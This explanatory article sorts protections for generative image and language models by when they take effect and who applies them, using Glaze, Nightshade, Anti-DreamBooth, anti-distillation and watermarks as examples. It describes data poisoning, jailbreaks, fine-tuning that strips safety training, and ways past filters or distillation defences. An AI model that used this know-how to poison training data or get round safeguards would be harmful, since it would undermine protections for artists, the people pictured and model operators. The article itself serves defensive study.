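# Training-time and inference-time protections for generative models: who can apply them and when they take effect

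## How a generative model is made and used, and where a protection can be added

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video after learning from a very large collection of examples. Some, like the models behind ChatGPT, write prose and code, and others, like Midjourney, turn a written description into a picture. People also use them to fake photographs of real people, imitate living illustrators and look for help with dangerous projects. Technical protections are meant to prevent these uses. A training-time protection takes effect while someone trains or fine-tunes a model, by changing what the model learns. An inference-time protection takes effect when someone runs the trained model, which the field calls inference, by changing what the model accepts, computes or returns.

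Who can apply which protection depends largely on who holds the data or the model at each step between publication and use. For example, a photographer might post a portrait on her own website, and biologists might publish an open-access article on how a mutation changes a virus's ability to infect cells. The photographer and her sitter worry about fake pictures. The biologists want readers and may be happy for a model to learn from their article, but a developer may fear that a model with this knowledge could help someone with bad intentions by answering follow-up questions.

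### Publication, scraping and selection

The photographer controls the file completely until she uploads it. She can shrink it, watermark it, alter its pixels or keep it to herself. The sitter may have no say, despite having at least as much to lose. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat release as the point where control of a picture passes from its owner to whoever processes it afterwards, who can even recompress or restore it. The biologists and their journal are in much the same position with the article.

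A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, then collects both pages. When it copies a picture, it usually also keeps the alt-text, a short description for people who cannot see the image. The picture and its alt-text form an image-text pair. The crawler's operator controls this step and does not need to contact anyone. Much of the material comes from ordinary sites. In *DanQing* (2026), a Chinese dataset of about 100 million pairs, the largest source was an e-commerce image host, which supplied only 3.6%. A WordPress blog host supplied 1.6%, and the image servers of the social network Weibo supplied 0.4%.

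Many datasets can draw on the same scrape. The open dataset *MONET* (2026) started from 2.9 billion image-text pairs in existing collections, more than 2.8 billion of them from three older datasets, LAION, COYO and CC12M. The largest LAION release alone has 5.85 billion pairs, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). LAION distributes web addresses and captions, so deleting a page stops later downloads from it but doesn't remove the copies that developers have already made.

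Developers then discard most of the material. Tencent's WeChat Vision group, which built the image model *WeLM-Image* (2026), gathered about 5 billion images from the internet, public and licensed datasets, and internal data, and kept about 0.6 billion. The group's filters removed small, blurred, duplicate and sexually explicit images, and a separate model scored pictures for visual appeal. *MONET* ended with 103.8 million pairs. A sharp, well-lit professional portrait is the sort of picture that passes these filters. Both projects also used other models to write new descriptions of the images, so a note beside the portrait asking people not to use it may already be lost by this stage.

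Developers continue to select images during training. For *JoyAI-Image* (2026), developers drew billions of images from photography platforms, web crawls and internal collections, and raised the threshold for including an image as training moved from low to high resolution. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven filtering stages throughout training. The portrait may therefore be used in one phase of training and excluded from the next.

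Text is sorted in a similar way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, curation can reduce copyright and privacy violations and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The developer decides whether to remove the virus article for that last reason.

### What a model learns in pretraining

Language models and image generators are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculations joined by adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs a huge number of examples through the network, repeatedly measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Pretraining a leading general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so few organisations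 can do it.

A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose the article contains the phrase "binds to a receptor", and the network gives "receptor" a probability of 2% after "binds to a". The error at that position is 3.9, whereas at 50% it would be 0.7. To lower the error across a huge body of text, the network has to learn grammar and, later, a good deal of virology. What it learns from the article is spread across the weights and mixed with what it learns from other texts on the subject, rather than stored as a file, although models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word.

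Most image generators work differently. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion as the dominant approach for images and video, and most of the technical protections it surveys target diffusion models. The usual design is latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computing power. It has an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder.

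The encoder compresses the picture. A portrait of 1024 by 1024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million colour values. The encoder of *WeLM-Image* shrinks each side eightfold and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position, which leaves about 262,000 numbers, a twelfth of the original. This compressed version is the picture's latent; call it z. The training program then draws random noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

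zₜ = (1 − t)z + tε

At t = 0.1 the face is nearly intact, and at t = 0.9 hardly anything of it remains. The denoiser receives the mixture, t and the caption, and estimates what separates the noisy version from the clean one. Rombach and colleagues used the noise ε itself as the target, while *WeLM-Image*, like other recent "flow-matching" models, uses the difference ε − z. Training reduces the error, which is the squared distance between the estimate and the target, over hundreds of millions of pictures.

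To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, 50 times in the standard version of *WeLM-Image* and eight in the fast one. The user's prompt steers every step, because the denoiser's layers take in a numerical encoding of the words along with the noisy latent. The decoder then turns the clean latent back into pixels. Rombach and colleagues saw an advantage in training the encoder and decoder only once and reusing them for many denoisers. But when several models share an encoder, someone can disrupt them all by targeting it.

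### Three ways to exploit a portrait

In pretraining, the portrait is one picture among hundreds of millions and usually has only a slight effect on the model. The model learns what portraits look like, and it may also learn this photographer's lighting if she is prolific and the captions name her. A user would struggle to get a recognisable picture of an unknown sitter by typing the sitter's name, but would have less trouble with a celebrity's.

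Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, is much more targeted. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) labelled three to five pictures of a subject with a rare, almost meaningless token followed by an ordinary noun such as "dog", then trained an image model on them for about 1,000 steps. To keep the model from drawing every dog as this particular one, they also trained it on up to 1,000 dog pictures it had generated beforehand. Training took about five minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip. Users could then include the token in a prompt to place the subject in any scene they described.

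The 30 test subjects were objects and animals. In a user study, participants judged the results more faithful to the subject than those of a rival method, Textual Inversion, in 68% of comparisons, and less faithful in 22%. Textual Inversion leaves the model's weights unchanged and optimises only the numerical representation of a new word. A third technique, LoRA, trains small added layers and needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists portraits of specific people and the styles of individual artists among the targets of unauthorised fine-tuning. Whoever has the model's weights, a suitable chip and a few pictures of the person controls the fine-tuning.

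Reference-based generation needs no training by the user, who supplies a portrait and an instruction while the model's weights stay unchanged. In *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), the encoder converts the supplied picture into latent tokens, and the software places them in one sequence with the tokens of the picture being generated, so that the denoiser can use them at each step. One demonstration begins with a photograph of a woman whose face is partly hidden behind an object. After three typed instructions, the object is gone and she is taking a selfie on a snowy street in Freiburg, in the same clothes. Each picture takes three to five seconds to generate. Compared with *DreamBooth*, the attacker needs one photograph instead of several and hardly any skill. A protection that works only by spoiling fine-tuning has no effect here, because the attacker doesn't fine-tune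 the model.

In latent diffusion, all three routes send the portrait through an encoder. A newer model, *WeLM-Image*, passes each reference picture through two encoders, one that preserves visual detail and one that captures objects, layout and text, so an attack on the first may leave the second working.

The article can be used in similar ways. A developer can pretrain a language model on it, someone else can fine-tune a finished model on it and fifty others like it, and any user can paste it into a chat window. Leaving it out of the pretraining data prevents only the first use.

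### Hosted and open-weight release

Once a model is ready, its developer decides how others may access it. With a hosted model, users send requests to a service and receive results, while the weights stay on the operator's machines. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Some developers offer both kinds of access. On 11 November 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of its H3-Image model and began selling access to the same model as a service.

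The operator of a hosted model controls the last steps of its use. A hosted product includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week. A hosted system can include a filter that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs, and the operator can change that filter the day after someone finds a way around it. The photographer has no control over these steps, but the operator could refuse requests to make her sitter appear undressed.

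Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. Developers can also build some resistance into the weights, and Batifol and colleagues report safety training against sexual images of people who have not consented and against child abuse material. This resistance remains in a downloaded model until someone trains it away. An attacker also doesn't have to sacrifice much quality to avoid hosted services. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

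### Why changes that people cannot see can mislead a model

The photographer's best chance to protect her picture is before she uploads it, and she can do so by exploiting a peculiarity of neural networks. For almost any picture x, there is a faint pattern δ such that x + δ looks the same to a person but changes the model's output. Researchers call x + δ an adversarial example, and for about a decade they studied such examples mainly as a security threat.

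Training uses calculus to work out how to change each weight so that the error falls. To find the pattern, one holds the weights fixed and uses the same calculus to work out how to change each pixel so that the error rises. Our portrait has 3.1 million colour values. Shifting each by one or two levels out of 255 is very hard to see, but the small effects add up when every shift is chosen to move the network's output the same way. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to networks learning to rely on faint statistical features of an image that human perception discards, and ten years of new architectures have not removed the problem.

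A protective perturbation is a small change that an owner makes to a picture so that an unwanted process fails on it. Zhang and colleagues require that the altered picture stay within a small distance of the original, so that people still enjoy looking at it, and that the process fail even after someone has compressed, resized or otherwise edited the file. Peng and colleagues describe two main targets in latent diffusion. The perturbation can make the encoder produce the latent of an unrelated image, or it can raise the denoiser's error so that the model learns badly from the picture. The owner adds the perturbation before publishing the picture, but it may take effect only much later, when someone trains a model on it.

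She will rarely know which model that will be. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a pattern computed on one network also misleads a separately trained one, probably because both rely on similar features. So she can compute the pattern on a public model, called a surrogate, and it may still work on the attacker's model. Her chances depend on how similar the two models are, and are better if the attacker's model contains the encoder she used than if it shares nothing with her surrogate. She cannot count on a match, because encoders vary widely. The six that *WeLM-Image* compares range from 84 million to 1.26 billion parameters and compress images in different ways.

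The biologists would find it much harder to protect their article this way, because text consists of discrete symbols and readers can see a changed word. It is therefore mostly up to the people who select the data, train the model and run the service to keep a model from learning or revealing what the article contains.

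## When a protection is applied, when it takes effect and who can change it

Training-time and inference-time protections are named for when they take effect. A photographer might alter her portrait this spring, and a stranger might fine-tune an image model on it two years later. If the alteration spoils the fine-tuning, it is a training-time protection. If the stranger instead gives the portrait to a finished editing model and the alteration makes the edit fail, it is an inference-time protection. The photographer does much the same work on the same day in both cases. The two terms don't specify who applies a protection, when they apply it, or whether it is revisable, meaning that they can still change it after an attacker has responded.

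In doubtful cases, it helps to consider the model whose misuse worries the protector. A training-time protection makes that model's weights different from what they would otherwise have been, while an inference-time protection leaves them unchanged.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) make a similar distinction in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* when they discuss Glaze and Nightshade, two programs that alter pictures before artists post them. Ordinary adversarial examples target the outputs of one fixed model, whereas artists use Glaze and Nightshade to distort what some future model learns, without knowing its architecture or training settings. Martin et al. call this a "train-time adversarial objective".

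### What an owner tries to achieve

Zhang and colleagues write the two requirements for an altered picture, that it stay close to the original and that the unwanted process fail on it, as a pair of conditions. If x is the original and x̃ = T(x) is the version that the owner publishes, she wants:

d(x, x̃) ≤ ε and F(g(x̃)) ≠ y

Here d measures how far the altered picture is from the original, and ε is the largest difference the owner will accept. F is the unwanted process, and y is the result it is meant to produce, such as a convincing picture of the sitter on a beach. g stands for anything the attacker does to the file after publication and before running F, from ordinary JPEG compression to a deliberate attempt to remove the alteration.

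Only F depends on when the protection takes effect. If the owner is protecting against editing, F is one run of a trained model. If she is protecting against fine-tuning, F includes both the training and the attacker's later image generation, so she has to predict how her alteration will affect hundreds of weight updates.

She also has to choose T before she knows F or g, while the attacker chooses both after he has her file. Her alteration should therefore work against a range of models and manipulations, and a test on one model with no manipulation is weak evidence that it does. Full access to the target model, which researchers who study attacks usually treat as the informative worst case, is the easy case for an owner, who seldom has it. Zhang and colleagues treat success against models she could not examine as the demanding standard.

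### Who can apply what

The owner's alteration is only one kind of protection. The table gives a clear example, where there is one, for each combination of party and time when the protection takes effect.

| Party | Works during training | Works during use | Can the party change it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Alters portraits so that fine-tuning on them fails | Alters a portrait so that an editing model mishandles it | Not in copies that others already have |
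| Platform | Makes scraping programs solve a puzzle | – | Yes, for later visits |
| Dataset curator | Removes near-duplicate pictures | – | Yes, for the next training run |
| Developer | Fine-tunes a model to forget an artist's style | Supplies software that steers generation away from unwanted pictures | Only in copies it still controls |
| Operator | Alters the pictures a service returns so that rivals learn badly from them | Checks prompts and refuses some | Yes, for later requests |

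The platform's puzzle is a CAPTCHA, a task that people can do and automated programs supposedly cannot. It is in the training column because it stops a picture from reaching a training set, but it would also stop a program that was fetching the picture for immediate editing. Zhang and colleagues survey CAPTCHAs built on adversarial examples and find no evidence of sustained use in a working service. A platform could also alter its users' uploads to block editing, but AdvFace, a platform-side method in the same survey, targets face recognition, not image generation. The curator has an empty cell because a curator hands over a dataset and has no part in running the model.

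One company often appears in several rows. A firm that selects its own data, trains a model and sells access to it can make up for a mistake in one row with a measure in another. For example, if it regrets training on the virus article, it can start screening questions about the virus tomorrow. The photographer can use only the protections in the first row, and the biologists can hardly use even those.

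### How much access an attacker has

Which attacks a protection stops also depends on what the attacker can access. Five levels of access cover most cases, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes attacks that fit them.

- A service user sends requests to a hosted model and sees the results. Such a user can try jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's safety measures, or can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.
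- A service user with fine-tuning access can also upload examples and have the operator train a private version of the model on them. Harmful examples can undo some of its safety training.
- A downloader of weights can run and retrain an open-weight model on a private machine, where nobody else sees the requests.
- A trainer of a new model chooses the data, the architecture and the training method. Protections inside other people's models are irrelevant unless the trainer uses those models' outputs.
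- A contributor of training data may have no access to the model at all, but can put misleading examples where a developer will collect them. This is called poisoning.

An attacker can combine these levels, which are not strictly ordered. For example, a rival who copies a hosted model is a service user while collecting answers and the trainer of a new model afterwards. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes service users by how many requests they can make, how many different prompts they have, and what the interface allows. Someone with more requests than prompts can repeat a question until they get a good answer. Some services also let users write the opening words of the model's reply. Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

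Wang and Luan sort attacks by the direction of influence between data and models. This makes it easy to see how one attack can assist another, such as when someone uses a copied model to help reconstruct the original's training data. But their data-to-model class includes poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks, which different parties have to stop. A curator can look for poisoned examples, but only an operator sees users' prompts.

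The word "attacker" can also be misleading. An artist who posts pictures altered with Nightshade is poisoning a future training set, so many security researchers would call her the attacker. Zhang and colleagues call her the protector and reserve "adversary" for whoever runs the unwanted process.

### Early alterations, refusals and watermarks

Suppose the photographer treats her portrait with PhotoGuard, a method that disrupts editing by a diffusion model. She does this before publishing the portrait, possibly before anyone has built the editor. PhotoGuard is still an inference-time protection because it never changes the editor's weights. Some alterations belong in both columns of the table. Zhang and colleagues identify five methods whose developers tested them both against finished models and against training on the protected pictures. For such a method, success in one setting is no evidence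 of success in the other.

Refusal training is a training-time protection, even though users see its effect only when the model declines a request. A developer fine-tunes a language model on examples of declined requests, which changes the model's weights. A separate program that screens prompts could show the user the same refusal, but that would be an inference-time protection.

Shi and colleagues describe the practical consequences of this distinction for image models. A developer can fine-tune a model to suppress a style, or leave the weights unchanged and steer each generation away from it. Steering is easier to add and reverse, but the model keeps the ability to produce the style, and users may be able to get at it with cleverly written prompts. Fine-tuning targets the ability itself, but risks making the model worse at drawing other things.

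Watermarks are harder to classify because they prevent nothing directly. In their general formulation, Zhang and colleagues replace the condition that F must fail with V(g(x̃)) = 1, which means that a chosen verifier V can still find the mark after the attacker has processed the file. Some marks leave a trace during training. With Radioactive Data, the owner makes small changes to images so that models trained on them later show a statistical sign of it. Other marks are added during generation. Tree-Ring, for example, puts a pattern into the random noise from which a picture starts. A watermark therefore enters a model or picture at an identifiable time, but its main use is as evidence in a later dispute. It may deter someone who fears being caught. If it doesn't, the person depicted can prove that a fake picture came from a particular service, but the watermark does not stop the picture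 from circulating.

### Altering outputs so that rivals cannot learn from them

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap models, and a rival can use it to copy a hosted model without access to its weights. The rival collects the teacher's outputs during inference, then trains the student on them. A provider that alters those outputs to affect the student's weights is therefore applying a training-time protection during inference.

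Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, do this for image services by retraining the teacher's decoder. The retrained decoder should return pictures that look almost the same as before but that a rival's encoder turns into very different latents. Training minimises

L = λᵥLᵥᵢₛ − λ_zL_latent − λ_cL_colour

The first term measures visible damage to the service's pictures and has by far the largest weight. The other two terms have minus signs, so training increases them. One measures how far a stand-in encoder's latents move, and the other measures how much the colours shift when a stand-in decoder rebuilds the picture. The provider does this training once, beforehand, and serving a picture then takes no longer than usual. Wang and colleagues found that Glaze, Nightshade and PhotoGuard, which optimise each picture separately, took about two minutes per picture, which is far too slow for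 a busy service.

In one test, the attacker collected pictures of animal faces from a service running the model PixArt and fine-tuned another model, SSD, on them. On an automatic quality scale, SSD's pictures scored 4.63 before fine-tuning, 3.10 after fine-tuning on pictures from the unprotected service, and 1.59 after fine-tuning on pictures from the service with the new decoder. By this measure, even the unprotected pictures made SSD worse, perhaps because the attacker had collected pictures for only 500 prompts. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the decoder would affect a rival who collects millions of pictures and does gain from them.

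The protection also weakened when the attacker first added random noise to the pictures. This brought the student's score back up to 2.74, about three quarters of the way to the unprotected result. On a second measure, which compares the student's pictures as a group with a reference set, adding noise recovered only about a third of the loss.

In *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave the service's model unchanged and pass each finished picture through a second network, WaveGuard, which adds a faint pattern in about 0.025 seconds. In tests on the styles of 28 painters, WaveGuard reduced the style similarity between the service's model and a student model trained on its pictures from 0.83 to 0.64. Mist, which needs about 20 seconds per picture, reduced it to 0.46 but damaged the pictures more visibly.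 DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean pictures, undid about 86% of WaveGuard's reduction. WaveGuard also had little effect when a rival had other sources of pictures. When eight of ten training pictures were clean, the student's style similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.84 when all ten were.

Language models have the same problem, and their defences have the same weakness. In antidistillation sampling, the provider's software favours words that it expects to harm a student model trained on the answers, and it estimates the harm using a small stand-in student. According to Libon and colleagues, this reduced the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%, so paying customers also got worse answers. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages. When Libon and colleagues deleted these passages before training, the student's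 accuracy rose considerably, without any extra requests to the teacher.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Distillation Game* why a student can recover so much. Let v be the value of an answer as training material. The provider's best policy is to multiply the probability of each answer by e^(−λv), which makes useful answers rarer. The student's best response is to weight each answer it receives by e^(ηv), which gives useful answers more influence. The student can do this entirely on its own machines, and in their experiments it raised accuracy by roughly 50% compared with training on all answers equally. They conclude that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop".

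*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that changes the style of a model's reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning with DIPPER, an older rewriting program, did not restore the performance of the student model trained on it. However, a rival could paraphrase it with a much stronger language model.

Providers already use blunter methods. OpenAI shows users summaries of its o-series models' reasoning rather than the full text, although Allouah and colleagues found that student models can learn something even from summaries. Wang and colleagues report that when a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 looks like distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This rerouting works only if the detector can distinguish rivals from customers, which a rival can make harder by spreading requests over many accounts and mixing them with ordinary ones.

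A provider has one advantage over the photographer because it can quickly install a different decoder if a rival learns to remove the alteration from its pictures. Every picture it serves from then on will carry the new alteration, but the pictures the rival has already collected will not change.

### Sorting by aim instead of stage

Shi and colleagues sort protections by aim into three classes: methods that control what a model can absorb or reveal, methods that constrain what it generates, and methods that supply evidence of ownership or misuse. They object to classifying protections by stage because methods that act at the same stage can have nothing else in common. During training, for example, one method may keep a model from retaining a protected picture, while another plants a watermark so that the owner can trace misuse later.

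The objection is valid but incomplete. Someone who wants to prevent fake pictures of herself has to know whether a method prevents anything, and knowing when it takes effect will not tell her. But the objectors' own classes obscure when a method takes effect, which she needs to know just as much. These classes put Anti-DreamBooth and PhotoGuard together as defences against personalisation, although Anti-DreamBooth alters photographs to spoil fine-tuning and PhotoGuard alters them to disrupt a finished editor. If she relies on Anti-DreamBooth alone, she may have no defence against an acquaintance with an editing app. The classes also separate MetaCloak from Anti-DreamBooth, although both spoil much the same kind of fine-tuning.

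Shi and colleagues list IDProtector among alterations that prevent unauthorised learning, so a reader could reasonably expect it to stop fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues, who do distinguish training from inference, place it among protections against reference-based generation, which involves no training. They report that five methods in that group were also tested against training, but IDProtector is not one of them.

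## Changes to published images that act when a model is trained on them

A photographer can alter a portrait before uploading it so that a model trained on it learns something wrong, or nothing useful. The right method depends on the kind of training she wants to disrupt. Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning, and Anti-DreamBooth is meant to stop them from fine-tuning a model on someone's face. Nightshade targets developers who pretrain on pictures they have no licence to use. Unlearnable examples, which come from research on image classifiers, are pictures altered to be useless as training data.

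Researchers first tested these methods between 2021 and 2023, on models that newer ones have since surpassed. The original results, given below, show that each method can work, but they are weak evidence about whether it works on a model released this year.

### Copying a style

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that an imitator can fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, on as few as 20 works by one artist in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, adds a protective perturbation to each work before the artist posts it.

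The difficulty is that an encoder's representation of a picture covers its objects, layout and colours as well as its style. A perturbation that shifts all of these uses up most of its small allowance of visible change on things the artist doesn't need to hide. Glaze avoids this by first making a second version of the picture. Suppose an illustrator has drawn a castle in thin ink lines. Glaze chooses a target style T, such as thick oil paint, and an existing model repaints the castle in that style. The repainted version, Ω(x, T), has the same castle in the same place, so its representation differs from that of the original x mainly in style. Glaze then looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

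‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Φ is the encoder, so the first term is the distance between the altered drawing and the repainted castle in the encoder's representation. LPIPS automatically estimates how visible a change is to people. The second term is zero until that estimate exceeds the limit p, and then it grows. The illustrator publishes x + δ, which still looks like an ink drawing. A model fine-tuned on many such drawings should associate her name with a style somewhere between ink and oil.

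If the target style T is too close to the artist's own, a model trained on her altered images will still imitate her well. Glaze therefore ranks the candidate styles by their distance from her work and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The protection works best if she keeps the same target for everything she posts, so that all the perturbations push the model toward the same style.

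For the main test, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on work by four living artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces, and by 195 historical artists, with 30 pieces each. Other artists then compared a selection of the imitations with the originals. With p set to 0.05, 94.3% of these raters judged the protection of the living artists successful or very successful, compared with 4.6% for unprotected pictures. For the historical artists, the figures were 93.3% and 4.2%.

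The raters counted both garbled pictures and pictures in the wrong style as successes for Glaze, which seems fair because an imitator has no use for either. The main test also favored Glaze because it computed its perturbations on the same encoder that the imitator used. With a different encoder, the success rate was still above 90%. Against Scenario.gg, a commercial fine-tuning service whose model the researchers did not know, the success rate was 92.5% for living artists.

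### Copying a face

Glaze works against an encoder that stays fixed. Someone who wants to defeat DreamBooth, the fine-tuning method of Ruiz and colleagues, has a moving target. The model that will produce the fake pictures doesn't exist until an attacker trains it, and its weights will depend on the very photographs that the owner is altering. Le, Phung and colleagues, in *Anti-DreamBooth*, write this as a problem with two levels:

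choose each δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ η, to maximise L(θ\*, xᵢ)

where θ\* minimises Σᵢ L_DB(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ)

In the lower level, the attacker adjusts the weights θ to reduce DreamBooth's training error L_DB on the altered photographs, producing θ\*. In the upper level, the owner wants the resulting model to have the largest possible denoising error L on the clean photographs xᵢ. When this error is large, the model has learned the altered pictures and cannot reconstruct the real face.

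To solve this exactly, the owner would have to repeat the whole fine-tuning after every small change to the pixels. Le and colleagues tried two approximations. In the simpler one, the owner fine-tunes a stand-in model on other, clean photographs of the same person, freezes it, and alters the new photographs to raise its error. But the attacker's model will learn from altered photographs, which this stand-in has never seen. The other approximation, which worked better on one of the two photograph collections and about equally well on the other, repeats three steps:

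1. Copy the stand-in model and train the copy briefly on clean photographs.
2. Change the pixels of the photographs slightly to raise the copy's error.
3. Train the stand-in itself briefly on the changed photographs.

The stand-in thus develops roughly as the attacker's model will. Each error measurement uses one randomly chosen noise level, because working backwards through an entire image generation is impractical. The procedure took about five minutes on an Nvidia A100 chip.

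Le and colleagues tested it on 50 people from each of the two collections, with four altered photographs per person, again using Stable Diffusion 2.1. On VGGFace2, a large and varied collection, a face detector found no face in 63% of the generated pictures, up from 7% without protection. When it did find one, the average similarity to the real person was 0.33, down from 0.63. The effect was much weaker on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity pictures, where detection failures rose from 10% to 31% and similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.50. The photographer's sharp, well-lit portrait is more like the pictures in CelebA-HQ.

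Forty people also judged sets of six generated pictures based on VGGFace2. On average, they rated 4.72 of the six as good quality without protection and 0.42 with it. The number that showed the right person fell less, from 3.70 to 1.16. So a model trained on protected images usually produced poor pictures, but about one in five was still recognisable, which could be enough for someone who wants to humiliate the person shown.

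Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were about as effective against version 2.1. Steering all the photographs towards a common target, as Glaze does with style, hardly worked for faces and left the similarity at 0.57 on VGGFace2.

### Pretraining without a licence

Glaze has little effect on pretraining, where a few altered pictures are mixed with hundreds of millions of clean ones. In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues needed about 800 pictures altered with Glaze's method to corrupt a model's output for a single concept. They needed about as many when they simply mislabelled pictures, such as by captioning cats as dogs. Mislabelling is also easy to catch, because a developer can use another model to check whether each picture matches its caption.

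With Nightshade, the picture and its caption both show a dog, but the encoder's representation of the picture resembles that of a cat. The owner selects a natural photograph whose caption is strongly associated with dogs. She then generates "a photo of a cat" with an open-weight model and perturbs the dog photograph until its representation is close to that of the generated cat. The formula has the same form as Glaze's, but the generated cat replaces the repainted castle, and the limit on visible change is somewhat looser, at 0.07.

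Nightshade needs far fewer pictures than mislabelling because its pictures all affect the model in a similar way. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary in pose, background and quality, so they change the model's weights in different directions and their effects partly cancel out. The altered ones all move the model towards the same standard image of a cat.

Shan and colleagues trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million image-text pairs, and continued training three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 pairs each. They attacked 121 concepts, both objects and art styles, and had an automatic classifier and 185 people judge the results. With 50 altered pictures for a concept, 70% to 80% of the pictures generated for it were wrong, and with 200, more than 84% were. An attack on "dog" also affected related words such as "puppy", so a user could not avoid the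 damage by rephrasing the prompt. Replacing every caption with one written by another model, a common step in preparing data, lowered the success rate by less than six percentage points, because that model still described the altered pictures of dogs as dogs.

In the same tests, Stable Diffusion XL got worse at drawing almost everything when it was trained on 100 altered pictures for each of 250 concepts. That is 25,000 altered pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, a proportion that artists are very unlikely to reach on the open web.

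Nightshade is meant to deter developers who ignore artists' requests not to train on their work, by giving them a reason to fear a damaged model. It doesn't keep a model from learning what an artist's work looks like. If a developer detects the altered pictures and discards them, the artist's work stays out of training, as she asked. Whether she is entitled to damage a model that other people use is a separate question.

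### Planting a false cue

Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Nightshade all lead a model to learn something wrong. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, tried to leave it with nothing to learn. A picture whose error is already close to zero teaches a model almost nothing. They therefore looked for noise that makes the error smaller:

minimise over θ the average of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

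Here f is a stand-in classifier with weights θ, and y is the correct label of picture x. No colour value may change by more than 8 levels out of 255. The software alternates between training the classifier for a few steps and adjusting the noise, and stops when the classifier labels nearly every altered picture correctly.

The simplest form adds the same faint pattern to every picture with a given label. If all the bird pictures contain one pattern, that pattern is the easiest way to recognise them, so the model learns it instead of features such as wings and beaks. The model then fails on ordinary photographs of birds, which lack the pattern. Noise computed separately for each picture also works, even though the pictures then share no single pattern.

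The classifier ResNet-18 normally reached 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. After training on pictures with noise made separately for each one, it reached 19.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. Huang and colleagues also altered the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset that included more than 10,000 other people. The model trained on this dataset recognised the 50 people in 16% of unaltered photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

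However, given two photographs of one of the 50, the model could still usually identify them as the same person, because it had learned from the clean pictures of thousands of other people how faces differ. An image generator also learns about faces from everyone else's pictures, so these results may not apply to generators. Zhang and colleagues use "unlearnable examples" as a general term that includes Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Nightshade, but most of the methods they list under it target classifiers or similar models.

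### When only some pictures are altered

Most of these results assume that the owner has altered every relevant picture in the training set. That is rarely realistic. Her old work is already in circulation, and friends of the sitter post photographs of their own. Le and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker has four photographs of a person and only some of them are altered:

| Altered photographs | No face found | Similarity to the person | Share of the full effect on similarity |
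|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 63% | 0.33 | 100% |
| 3 of 4 | 50% | 0.43 | 67% |
| 2 of 4 | 29% | 0.53 | 33% |
| 1 of 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 7% |
| None | 7% | 0.63 | 0% |

The last column shows the drop in similarity as a fraction of the full drop of 0.30. One clean photograph removes a third of the protection, and three remove nearly all of it.

Protection depends on the share of altered photographs among those the attacker picks, which the person photographed can't control. Suppose 15 of a person's 20 online photographs are altered. An attacker who picks four at random will get three altered ones on average, which leaves about two thirds of the protective effect. If all four happen to be unaltered, there is no protection.

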